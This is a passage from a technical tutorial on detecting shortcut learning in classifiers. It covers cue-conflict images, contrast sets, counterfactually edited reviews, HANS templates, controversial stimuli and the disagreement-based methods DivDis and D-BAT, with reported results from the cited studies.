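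The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three from each category. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so that no network would fail on a combined image because it could not recognise one of the parts. They then combined the pictures using style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the local patterns of another. They used 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category.

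The usual summary is the *shape bias*,

N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and N_texture the number that match the texture.

| Who classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The experimenters told people that there was no right or wrong answer. In a control experiment, they told another group to ignore the shape and name the texture, and that group still showed a substantial shape bias.

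The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. A network that gives 600 shape answers and 300 texture answers out of 1,000 has a shape bias of 67%, and so does one that gives 20 and 10 and matches neither cue on the rest. A report of shape bias should therefore include the number of answers that match either cue.

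Eighty of the 1,280 images had a matching shape and texture, such as a cat's shape with cat fur. The researchers left these out of the calculation because they contain no conflict, but such images make a good control. If a network can't recognise a cat after style transfer has applied cat fur to it, the process has spoiled the image, and the network's answers to the conflict images mean little.

### How strong each cue is

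Style transfer also covers the white background with the texture, so a cue-conflict image may contain more elephant skin than cat. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) tested whether this affects measured shape bias by gradually fading the background to white. Every model's shape bias rose as the background faded. With a fully white background, it was 70–80% for the vision transformers and nearly 100% for a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images.

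*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues that if the score measured how well a network represents shape, removing texture from the background should hardly change it. The paper also found that training networks on stylised images, which is meant to make them use shape, raised their scores on the standard test about as much as masking the background raised an ordinary network's score. A higher score may therefore partly reflect less attention to the background.

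This criticism weakens "shape bias" as a measure of ability more than it weakens the original finding, since the networks did follow texture on the images they saw. It also fits the earlier distinction between predictive and available features, because both cues were fully present but one covered more of the picture. A conflict test therefore measures a preference at particular strengths of the two cues, and varying those strengths is better than reporting one number.

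The texture can also contain shapes. Animals have skin or fur that can fill a picture evenly, but bottles have no such surface, so Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many bottles side by side as the "bottle texture". *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows cue-conflict images in which contours from the texture picture are still visible. A network that answers "bottle" to such an image might have recognised a bottle's shape.

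Models that combine vision with language have shown a stronger shape bias than the early networks. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8% when such models answer questions about the images. Most scored higher than CLIP ViT-L/14, the image encoder many of them use, which scored roughly 60%, but all scored well below people. These models are now old. More recently, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image encoders on its own set of small conflict images. Standard encoders still mostly followed texture, while those trained with language guidance moved clearly towards shape.

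Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the formula is the same. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) calculates a bias for each category and reports the median. A few unusual categories barely affect the median but could noticeably change a score pooled over all images.

Crossing takes little effort once the parts exist, since 208 source pictures were enough for thousands of combinations. Most of the work is in choosing parts that are recognisable by themselves. Crossing suits features that occupy separate pieces of an input, such as an object and its background, or that an algorithm can separate. It is much less useful for a review, where replacing the opinion means rewriting the sentences around it.

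### Editing real examples by hand

An editor can instead start with a real example in a filled cell and change either the spurious feature, which should leave the correct answer unchanged, or the intended feature, which should reverse it. Either edit moves the example into a missing cell.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) mostly uses edits that change the correct answer. A *contrast set* is a test example plus a few slightly altered versions of it. Researchers who knew each task well, usually the people who had built the dataset, wrote contrast sets for ten language datasets, with up to about 1,000 edited examples per dataset. The table below gives results for six of the datasets. *Consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original.

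| Dataset | Task | Original score | Edited score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
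| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

(The DROP scores measure the overlap between the model's answer and the right one. The others are percentages correct.)

The last row shows how pairs can reveal a rule that single scores hide. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase after "with" belongs to "talks". If "great urgency" replaces "local US commanders", the phrase belongs to "demanded". A parser that made no use of the phrase and chose the same word for both sentences in a pair would be right about exactly one of them, so its consistency would be zero. With scores of 64.7% and 46.0%, consistency can range from 10.7% to 46.0%. The actual figure is close to the bottom of that range, so the parser seems to have made little use of the phrase.

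Some of the edits tested a rule that Gardner and colleagues had named in advance. When a DROP question asks which of two events happened first, the answer is usually the event the passage mentions first, so the researchers rearranged the events or changed their dates. In a sample of 100 edits, the model scored 47.3 on questions with reordered events and 67.5 on questions with added reasoning steps. The overall results are harder to attribute to a particular rule, because an edit that reverses the correct answer tests every rule that depends only on what the editor left unchanged.

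Edited examples might also be harder than the originals. To check this, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions from each of four datasets. Their score fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, much less than the models' scores did. On Quoref, which asks whom or what a passage refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

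For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17–50 hours for 1,000 examples. Edits for the parsing task took 10–15 minutes each, because few sentences can be changed in the required way and someone has to redo the grammatical labels. The editors worked without seeing a model's answers, to avoid tailoring the examples to one model's quirks.

### What happens when many people edit

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,500 film reviews so that positive ones became negative and negative ones became positive, changing only what they had to. Each review took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65. The team read every rewritten review and rejected about 2%. The method is called counterfactual augmentation because researchers can add the edited examples to a training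 set, but they can also use them as a test.

A support vector machine, a simple classifier that used only word counts, was trained on 1,707 original reviews and scored 80.0% on original reviews and 51.0% on edited ones. BERT, trained on the same reviews, fell from 87.4% to 82.2%. With 19,000 training reviews, BERT scored 93.2% and 88.3%. Gardner and colleagues had experts edit the same reviews and found that accuracy fell by 9.6 points with the same BERT setup, about twice as much, so the drop can depend on who edits the reviews as well as on the model.

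Spurious features account for only part of the support vector machine's fall in accuracy. Some workers reversed a review's sentiment by hinting at sarcasm, for instance by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic", or by writing that a world was "supposed" to be fantastic. The positive words are still there, and a classifier that only counts words can't detect that their meaning has changed. It would fail on such an edit even if it had learned to use only opinion words.

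The text that the editors left alone provides better evidence of spurious features. The researchers deleted the edited parts from the training reviews, which left text compatible with either label. Simple classifiers trained on this text still scored 58–60% on ordinary reviews. BERT scored 49%, so it learned nothing useful from the remaining text.

The edited reviews also have their own patterns. BERT could distinguish edited from original reviews 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These patterns are harmless if edited reviews are positive as often as negative, as they were here. If the workers had only turned positive reviews into negative ones, "looks edited" would have predicted "negative", and the test would have introduced a new coincident rule.

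Even when reviews are edited in both directions, the edits can leave traces that differ by direction. The support vector machine trained on edited reviews scored 91.2% on other edited reviews but only 58.3% on originals. The workers may have used the same few words when they needed to sound pleased or disappointed. Or they may just have made the opinions more explicit, which would be less of a problem.

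When workers reversed the opinion in a review, they often also changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". This kept the review coherent, but the edited review doesn't help test whether a classifier relies on star ratings. The edit moves the review from one filled cell of the table to the other, where a classifier that uses only the rating is still right.

Editors can also change too little. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) represents an edit as a shift in the intended features and a shift in the spurious ones. The ideal edit shifts only the intended features, but according to the paper, editors often change just a few of them. If a review praises the plot, acting and music, and an editor reverses only the praise for the plot, the correct answer may be unclear. Different people also choose different places to edit. When two workers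 rewrote the same review, only about a quarter of the positions that either worker changed were changed by both.

Editing by hand works well when the rival rule concerns natural language and a few hundred careful examples are enough. Experts are worth their higher cost when the distinction is subtle. Passing is only weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can show that a model has gone wrong near an example but cannot confirm that it has the right rule there.

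### Sentences from templates

If a rival rule depends on sentence structure, a template can produce any number of test examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used templates to build HANS, a test of textual entailment, which is whether a premise implies a hypothesis. HANS targets three rules for answering "entailment". Each rule gives the wrong answer in the examples below. Each accuracy is an average over the rule's five templates for which "entailment" is wrong.

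| Answer "entailment" when the hypothesis... | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| is an unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

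This BERT model was trained on MNLI and scored 84% on MNLI's ordinary test. The word-overlap rule applies and is right on 2,158 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, and it applies and is wrong on only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't. A model could fit those 133 with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

HANS has 30 templates, each with 1,000 examples. Half of the templates produce pairs for which "entailment" is correct, and these serve as a control. BERT scored at least 98% on all but one of the control templates, so it had no general difficulty with the short, unusual sentences. On the other half, it did not always follow the overlap rule. It was right 39% of the time when the premise had two people joined by "and", but never when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object.

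McCoy and colleagues wrote the templates to limit other reasons for failure. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, because a model could reject "The book read the student" without comparing it with the premise. They also used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions.

Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored 76%, even after the researchers excluded the 105 of 200 who failed simple control questions. HANS is therefore hard for people in a hurry. But the crowd workers made about as many mistakes on pairs where the overlap rules gave the right answer as on pairs where the rules gave the wrong one, so their errors don't suggest that they used those rules.

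To test whether the models were capable of the task, the researchers retrained them with 30,000 similar examples added. Most then did very well, so their original failure came largely from what they had learned from MNLI. In a variation, the added examples included passive premises that did not imply the hypothesis but none that did, and BERT scored 0% on test cases where a passive premise did imply it. It had probably learned from the templates that a passive premise means "no entailment".

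Newer models can still do poorly on HANS. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven versions of the language models OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 128 entailment examples. Their average accuracies on HANS were between 51% and 67%, where a model that always answered "entailment" would get 50%. The best of them scored 98% on new examples from its training source. But 128 examples is very little training, and the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

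Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether scores on different unfamiliar test sets correlate after controlling for the score on familiar data. The correlation was positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the pattern varied from model to model. That makes sense if each set separates the intended rule from different rivals. For example, a good score on HANS is evidence against the three overlap rules but little evidence against other rivals.

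Almost all the work of making a template is in writing it and choosing its vocabulary. After that, generating another thousand examples takes no extra effort, but they are so alike that they add less evidence than a thousand varied examples would. Templates suit rules about word order, grammar or the presence of a word, and they give exact control over everything else. They are a poor choice when a rule might behave differently in natural text, which is usually longer and messier.

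### Edits by language and image models

Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the correct answer, because this would usually require a model that can already do the task. That objection was strong in 2020 but no longer is for judging the sentiment of a review, where checking the edits is now harder than making them.

Anyone generating edited examples has to decide how much to change. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and had a language model rewrite reviews more loosely to reverse their sentiment. The rewritten reviews worked well as additional training data, in some settings better than edits by people. But a loose edit is usually worse for testing one named rule, because the more it changes, the harder it is to tell which change affected the model's answer.

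Ravuru and Srivastava checked GPT-4o's edits with code and a second language model, and also checked a sample of 100. In that sample, 94 edits had kept the right label, so the true share of edits that did could plausibly be between 87% and 97%.

The language model that checks the answer may have learned the same coincident rule as the model under test. If it also relies on star ratings, it will reject the reviews where opinion and rating conflict, which are the ones the test needs. Hiding the rating before asking the checker for the sentiment avoids this problem. The same precaution works whenever the spurious feature can be removed without damaging the rest of the example.

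Images are harder to check this way because code cannot confirm that only the intended part has changed. DeGrave and colleagues' image-generating network changed the lungs as well as the markers, so its X-rays would be poor divergence cases for testing whether a model relies on the markers or the lungs. Swapping the markers directly is a better way to test their effect.

People sometimes disagree about how to label a generated example. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) had participants label generated variations of texts according to their own understanding of the categories, and therefore judged each person's model by that person's labels. Participants did not agree strongly on the labels for a dataset about emotions. For a test with a single answer key, it would be better to discard the examples on which people disagree.

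Generation makes sense when a test needs hundreds of natural examples that are easy to check. If an expert has to judge every output anyway, generation saves much less work.

### A worked example with star ratings

Suppose a team has trained a classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative, and suspects that it relies on the star rating. The intended rule is to label a review by the opinion its writer expresses. The rival rule is to label it positive if it mentions a rating above 5 out of 10 and negative if it mentions a lower one.

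An obvious divergence case is "I loved every minute. 2 stars out of 10." Unfortunately, it has no agreed answer. A reader might suspect a typing error or sarcasm, and the writer's own rating is arguably part of the opinion that the classifier should use. The team can avoid this by giving the rating to someone else:

| | High rating | Low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Positive opinion | **A.** The local paper gave this film 9 stars out of 10. I was gripped throughout. | **B.** The local paper gave this film 2 stars out of 10. I was gripped throughout. |
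| Negative opinion | **C.** The local paper gave this film 9 stars out of 10. I was bored throughout. | **D.** The local paper gave this film 2 stars out of 10. I was bored throughout. |

Both the intended rule and the rival rule label A positive and D negative, so A and D are controls. B and C are the divergence cases because the intended rule labels B positive and C negative, while the rival rule does the opposite. If the classifier gets A or D wrong, it probably has trouble with the sentences themselves.

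All four examples omit "but" between their sentences, even B and C, where the paper and the reviewer disagree. Including it there would give the divergence cases a word that the controls lack.

These short texts don't look much like real reviews, so the team also edits longer ones. Both of the following pairs start with a positive review and a high rating.

| Pair | Before | After | Intended rule | Rival rule |
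|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change the rating | The ending is superb and the whole cinema was in tears. One critic gave it 9 stars out of 10. | The ending is superb and the whole cinema was in tears. One critic gave it 2 stars out of 10. | Positive, then positive | Positive, then negative |
| 2. Change the opinion | The plot is clever and the jokes are hilarious. One critic gave it 8 stars out of 10. | The plot is tedious and the jokes are dreadful. One critic gave it 8 stars out of 10. | Positive, then negative | Positive, then positive |

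One edited review is positive and the other is negative, so signs of editing do not predict the label. For a full set, the team would make the same two edits to negative reviews with low ratings. The edit in the second pair should reverse both opinions, because "the plot is tedious and the jokes are hilarious" would have no clear correct label.

If the classifier changes its answer in the first pair, it might be reacting to any change of number. We can test this by replacing the critic's sentence with "I saw it on screen 9" in one copy and "I saw it on screen 2" in the other. A classifier that uses ratings specifically should give both copies the same answer.

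Because the tests above attribute the rating to a critic, a classifier that has learned to use only ratings that writers give in their own name would pass them all. To check for this, the team can add "I give it 9 stars out of 10" or "I give it 2 stars out of 10" to the same review and measure how far the predicted probability moves. The change shows how much the rating affects the prediction, even when the rating contradicts the rest of the review and nobody can say which label is correct.

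### Checklist for accepting a divergence case

1. **The rules disagree.** Someone has written down the answer that each rule gives, without consulting the model.
2. **People agree on the correct answer.** At least two people who do not know the purpose of the edit give the answer that the intended rule requires.
3. **The intended feature is as planned.** If it was meant to stay the same, people give the same answer before and after the edit when the spurious feature is hidden. If it was meant to change, no part of the old version is left to contradict the new one.
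4. **Nothing else has changed.** A word-by-word or pixel-by-pixel comparison shows only the planned edit, or the team has listed the other changes and made control edits for them.
5. **The edit does not give away the label.** Across the whole set, edited examples have each correct answer equally often, and no favourite word or visual flaw goes with one of them.
6. **The input is not too strange.** The model gives the right answer to examples made in the same way on which both rules agree.
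7. **The model's answer played no part in the choice.** A case that meets the other conditions stays in the set whether the model gets it right or wrong.

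## Finding divergence cases by making models disagree

Crossing and editing both start from a named rival rule. If nobody has named one, researchers can train several models to fit the same examples and look for inputs where their answers differ. Any such input is a divergence case for the rules those models have learned, even if nobody can yet describe the rules.

Some divergence cases are more useful than others. Suppose a stars-and-moons network has learned to label by shape, by size or by location. One test image cannot show which, because there are three rules and only two possible answers, so at least two of the rules must agree. Two images can be enough:

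| Test image | Shape rule | Size rule | Location rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small star in a moon quarter | Star | Moon | Moon |
| Large moon in a moon quarter | Moon | Star | Moon |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers. If the network answers "star" both times, it uses none of the three rules. But a majority vote of the three features gives "moon" both times, as the location rule does. A team that also suspects a majority vote needs a third image to tell the two apart, such as a small moon in a star quarter.

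With two labels, k cases can separate at most 2^k rules. Separating a thousand rules therefore takes at least ten cases, and often more, because inputs that split the rules evenly may not exist.

### How many cases a set of rules needs

*Machine Learning* (Mitchell, 1997) defines the *version space* as the set of candidate rules consistent with all the training examples. For the stars-and-moons training set, it contains the 64 rules counted earlier. A label on a new input shrinks the version space only if the remaining rules disagree about that input.

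Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked for the fewest examples that a teacher who knows the right rule can show to exclude all the others. The *teaching dimension* of a set of rules is this number for the rule that needs the most examples. For shape, size and location, the teaching dimension is one, since each rule has an image that excludes the other two (for shape, the small star in a moon quarter).

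Someone who doesn't know the right rule needs a list of inputs that separates every pair of rules, such as the two images in the table. Goldman and Kearns call this a *universal identification sequence*.

They also show that finding the shortest list of examples for a given rule is equivalent to the set cover problem. Each possible input covers the rivals it would exclude, and the aim is to cover all the rivals with as few inputs as possible. No known algorithm solves this efficiently in general, but repeatedly choosing the input that excludes the most remaining rivals gives a list within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

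In the worst case, the intended rule answers "yes" to every input, and each rival answers "no" to a single, different input. Each test then excludes just one rival, so a thousand rivals need a thousand tests. A practical test has to focus on rivals that differ from the intended rule on many inputs.

### Querying a committee

For most learners the version space is too large to list, but a few of its members may be enough to find useful inputs. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training a committee of models on the same data and asking for a label where the models disagree most. For two toy problems, a number-guessing game and a simple linear classifier, they found that the error falls exponentially with the number of labels. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved this for a committee of two that filters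 a random stream of inputs, as long as the information gained per label stays above some positive bound.

The guessing game shows why a committee needs fewer labels. The unknown rule is a threshold between 0 and 1, and an input is "high" if it lies above the threshold. The labels so far narrow the threshold to an interval. For each new input, the algorithm draws two thresholds at random from this interval, one for each committee member, and requests the label only if the input falls between them. If all thresholds and inputs are equally likely at the start, each label shrinks the interval to 60% of its length on average. After 14 labels, its expected length is below 0.001. Labelling random inputs would take about 2,000 labels to reach the same length, because most of the inputs would fall outside the interval and so would not shrink it.

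The committee reduces the number of labels needed, but finding disagreements still requires checking many inputs. When the interval is 0.001 long, the two members disagree on only about one input in 3,000.

This calculation assumes that the committee members are a random sample of the rules that fit, but networks trained on the same data share preferences for some rules over others. All four of Shah and colleagues' convolutional networks used the digit to classify the images of a digit above a vehicle. A committee of these four would agree about a "one" above a car, so the method would never select that image for labeling, even though its label could show that the networks were using the wrong half of the image.

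### Images that make two networks disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, generated images to make networks disagree, in order to find out which networks classify images most as people do. Accurate networks mostly agree on ordinary photographs, which makes photographs a weak test. For networks A and B and two classes, say the digits 7 and 3, they gave each image x the score

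min{p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x), 1 − p_B(7 | x)},

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability, according to network A, that the image contains a 7. The score is high only if A finds a 7 and no 3 while B finds a 3 and no 7. Suppose A gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 3, and B gives 0.8 to the 3 and 0.3 to the 7. The score is then 0.7, just below the researchers' cutoff of 0.75, because B has not firmly ruled out the 7.

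The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises a smoothed version of the score. It can fail, for instance if both networks assign exactly the same images to each of the two digits.

When the search for a controversial image succeeds, the two networks disagree about whether the image contains a 7, so at least one must be wrong. An ordinary adversarial example, which is an image altered to change one network's answer, doesn't guarantee an error. The new answer is wrong only if the alteration left the correct answer unchanged, and after a large alteration people may agree with the network. The same image can also fool both networks, in which case it doesn't distinguish them. The search for a controversial image needs no correct labels, and people only have to judge the result.

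Golan and colleagues tested nine networks and other classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Most of the models were *discriminative*, meaning they learned only to map images to labels. The controversial images for a pair of discriminative models usually looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong. A *generative* model, which learns what images of each digit look like, best predicted people's ratings.

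No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's average ratings did. On the ordinary digits alone, the discriminative models did better than the generative one, so ranking the models on familiar images would have given a different order.

Meaningless images are of limited use for finding out which rule a network learned. They show that both networks respond to something people ignore, but they would fail the earlier requirement that a divergence case not be too strange. One remedy is to search only among plausible images. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, did this with software that generates faces from adjustable settings. They compared six networks with the same architecture trained on different tasks, and asked people to arrange pairs of faces by how different they looked.

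No network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others on either randomly generated faces or faces chosen to cover a wide range of differences. On controversial faces, one network did significantly better than the other five, and a second controversial set gave the same result. That network had been trained to recover the settings of the generator that made the faces, which may have given it an advantage. The experiment still shows that a targeted test set can reveal a difference that two ordinary ones miss.

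### When the search can be exact

A long search that finds no disagreement between two networks doesn't prove that they always agree. Such a proof is sometimes possible for rules written as short computer programs.

In programming by example, software looks for a program that fits a few input-output pairs. *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example* (Clymo, Manukian et al., 2019) discusses *program aliasing*, where many programs fit the same pairs. For example, if the list [1, 3, 7] should give 7 and [2, 5] should give 5, "return the largest number" and "return the last number" both fit. A *distinguishing input* is one on which two candidate programs give different outputs, such as [2, 1] for these two.

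A constraint solver can look for a divergence case between two rules, P and Q, by searching for an input x that satisfies P(x) ≠ Q(x). It either returns such an x or reports that none exists. For "return the largest number" and "sort the list in ascending order, then return the last number", no non-empty list satisfies the condition, so there is no need to choose between them.

A solver can use this to find the intended program. It looks for two programs that fit all the examples so far and an input on which they differ. A person gives the correct output for that input, which eliminates at least one of the two programs, and the search repeats. If the solver proves that no such pair is left, all the remaining programs are equivalent. They compute the intended rule if that rule can be written in the chosen programming language. If it can't, the procedure may end with no program, or with one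 that is wrong on inputs the person was never asked about.

Solvers are not always this reliable. Clymo and colleagues used one for a related purpose, generating varied inputs that exercise different parts of a known program. Even for their small list-manipulation language, they say a complete procedure might be unrealistic to expect, and one of their methods can fail to determine whether a solution exists.

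### DivDis: training heads to disagree

Since independently trained networks tend to learn the same easy rule, another approach is to build disagreement into the training. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced one such method, DivDis. The paper's running example is a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. DivDis also needs unlabelled photographs that include some of the missing combinations, such as cows on sand.

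DivDis trains one network with several *heads*, which are separate output layers that share the rest of the network. It proceeds in two stages:

1. **Diversify.** Every head learns to label the training examples correctly, while a further term in the loss makes the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs as unrelated as possible.
2. **Disambiguate.** The software ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree about them. A person labels the most disputed ones, and the head that is right most often wins.

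The loss for the first stage is

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ).

L_xent is the standard classification loss of head fᵢ on the labelled data. L_MI is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much knowing one answer helps predict the other. L_reg keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix, such as the one in the training labels. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the terms.

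Rewarding disagreement alone would not ensure that the heads use different features. A head could disagree with a background classifier on every unlabelled photograph by using the background and predicting the opposite label. Their mutual information would still be high, because each prediction would determine the other. If each animal and each background appears in half the photographs, independently of one another, the mutual information between two background heads is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), whether they always agree or always disagree. Between a background head and an animal head, it is zero. It is also zero for a head that always predicts "cow", which is why the loss needs L_reg.

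Lee and colleagues used two heads and 16 labels by default. When two heads disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one is right. If the better head is right on 80% of the disputed inputs, one label identifies it 80% of the time, and 16 labels identify it about 99% of the time, assuming the inputs are independent.

DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds when bird type always matched background in the labelled training set. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and using extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to use the bird. In the same setting, DivDis with four extra labels did better than two other methods of using extra labels with 128.

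On the digit-and-vehicle images, where the vehicle was now the intended feature, DivDis scored over 75%, while ordinary training did no better than chance. One label was enough to find the better head. A person who knew the purpose of the task could also pick the right head without any new labels, by looking at heatmaps on a training image, which showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle.

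Results were less consistent on datasets that already contained exceptions. The table compares DivDis with JTT, a method that gives more weight to examples an initial model got wrong. The columns show worst-group accuracy when researchers chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy and when they chose them by average accuracy.

| Dataset | Method | Settings chosen by worst group | Settings chosen by average |
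|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| CelebA | DivDis | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| CelebA | JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |

DivDis needs less information about the groups, because its settings can be chosen by average accuracy without knowing which feature is spurious. But it scored a poor 55% on CelebA however the settings were chosen.

### D-BAT: one model after another

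Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains an initial model in the ordinary way and then holds it fixed. A new model learns to fit the same labelled data while giving different answers on unlabelled data. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for labels 0 and 1, the penalty for agreeing on an unlabelled input is

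−log(p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)).

The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would give different labels if each drew a label at random from its own probabilities. The penalty is 2.35 if both models give 95% to the same label and 0.10 if they give 95% to opposite labels.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where colour and shape both predict every training label, the initial model uses only colour, and the unlabelled data include examples where the two conflict. The new model then learns to use only shape. The unlabelled data have to include examples from the missing cells of the earlier two-by-two table, but nobody has to identify which examples those are.

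The researchers also tried unlabelled data that differed from the test data. For the digit-and-vehicle task, for example, they used digits above images of frogs, cats and other things that were not cars or trucks. The results below are for the better of the two models, chosen by validation accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, different unlabelled data |
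|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours in tissue from several hospitals | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The tumour images (the Camelyon17 dataset) are the most realistic of these tests, because nobody had planted a coincidence in them. DivDis also did well on them, scoring 90.4%. But the scores don't show which rules the models disagreed about, so they are better evidence that the methods improve accuracy than that the methods identify a particular shortcut.

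Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT can also create a new shortcut. If the unlabelled photographs came from a different camera, the new model could give the same answers as the initial model but reverse them whenever it detects that camera. It would fit the labelled data and disagree on all the unlabelled data without learning anything new about cows or camels.

### Why the unlabelled data matter so much

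Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that D-BAT and DivDis both depend heavily on d, the rate at which the intended and coincident rules diverge in the unlabelled data. On the digit-and-vehicle task, D-BAT worked best when d was 1, and DivDis when it was 0.5. Away from these values, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points.

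The two loss functions explain the difference. The table gives the penalty a second model would get for using the intended rule if the first already uses the coincident rule. The DivDis column assumes that both labels are equally common and the heads are certain of their answers. The D-BAT column assumes that both models are always 95% confident.

| d in the unlabelled data | DivDis penalty | D-BAT penalty |
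|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

At d = 1, the intended and coincident rules give opposite labels on every unlabelled example. D-BAT rewards this complete disagreement, but DivDis penalises it as heavily as complete agreement. At d = 0, the unlabelled data contain no divergence cases, so neither method can work.

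Data from ordinary use may well have a low d, since a coincidence strong enough to shape the training set often holds elsewhere too. The benchmarks use balanced unlabelled data, so they are an unusually easy setting for DivDis. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating d and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable d. Both suggestions are sensible if someone already suspects a particular rival rule. But estimating d requires comparing the intended rule with a specific rival, and the main advantage of these methods was that they didn't require anyone to name one.

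The choice of network mattered almost as much. On Waterbirds without exceptions and on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in different visual styles, the best combination of architecture and pretraining beat the next best by 10 to 20 points. No combination was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, did not reliably predict which would work.

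The best architecture could even change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two coincident rules. A fully connected network tends to learn one, and the convolutional network ResNet18 tends to learn the other. They then trained D-BAT on two sets of unlabelled images. In each set, one rule was always wrong and the other was right half the time.

| Rule that is always wrong in the unlabelled data | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
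|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network prefers | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one ResNet18 prefers | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT starts from whatever rule the initial model learns. It did well when that rule was always wrong on the unlabelled images, because disagreeing with the rule then meant giving the right answer.

### Disagreements about the wrong thing

Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from training more than two models to find the intended rule. On Waterbirds without exceptions, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy with one network was 57.1% whether it trained two, three, four or five models. DivDis got worse with many heads, such as 64.

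They also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. For any set of n unlabelled inputs, there can be 2n − 1 rules that all fit the training data and agree pairwise on at most half the inputs, yet none is right on more than half. For example, suppose there are four inputs and the correct answer to each is "star". There are six ways to answer "star" to exactly two of them and one way to answer "moon" to all four. Any two of these seven sets of answers agree on at most two inputs, and none has more than two correct answers.

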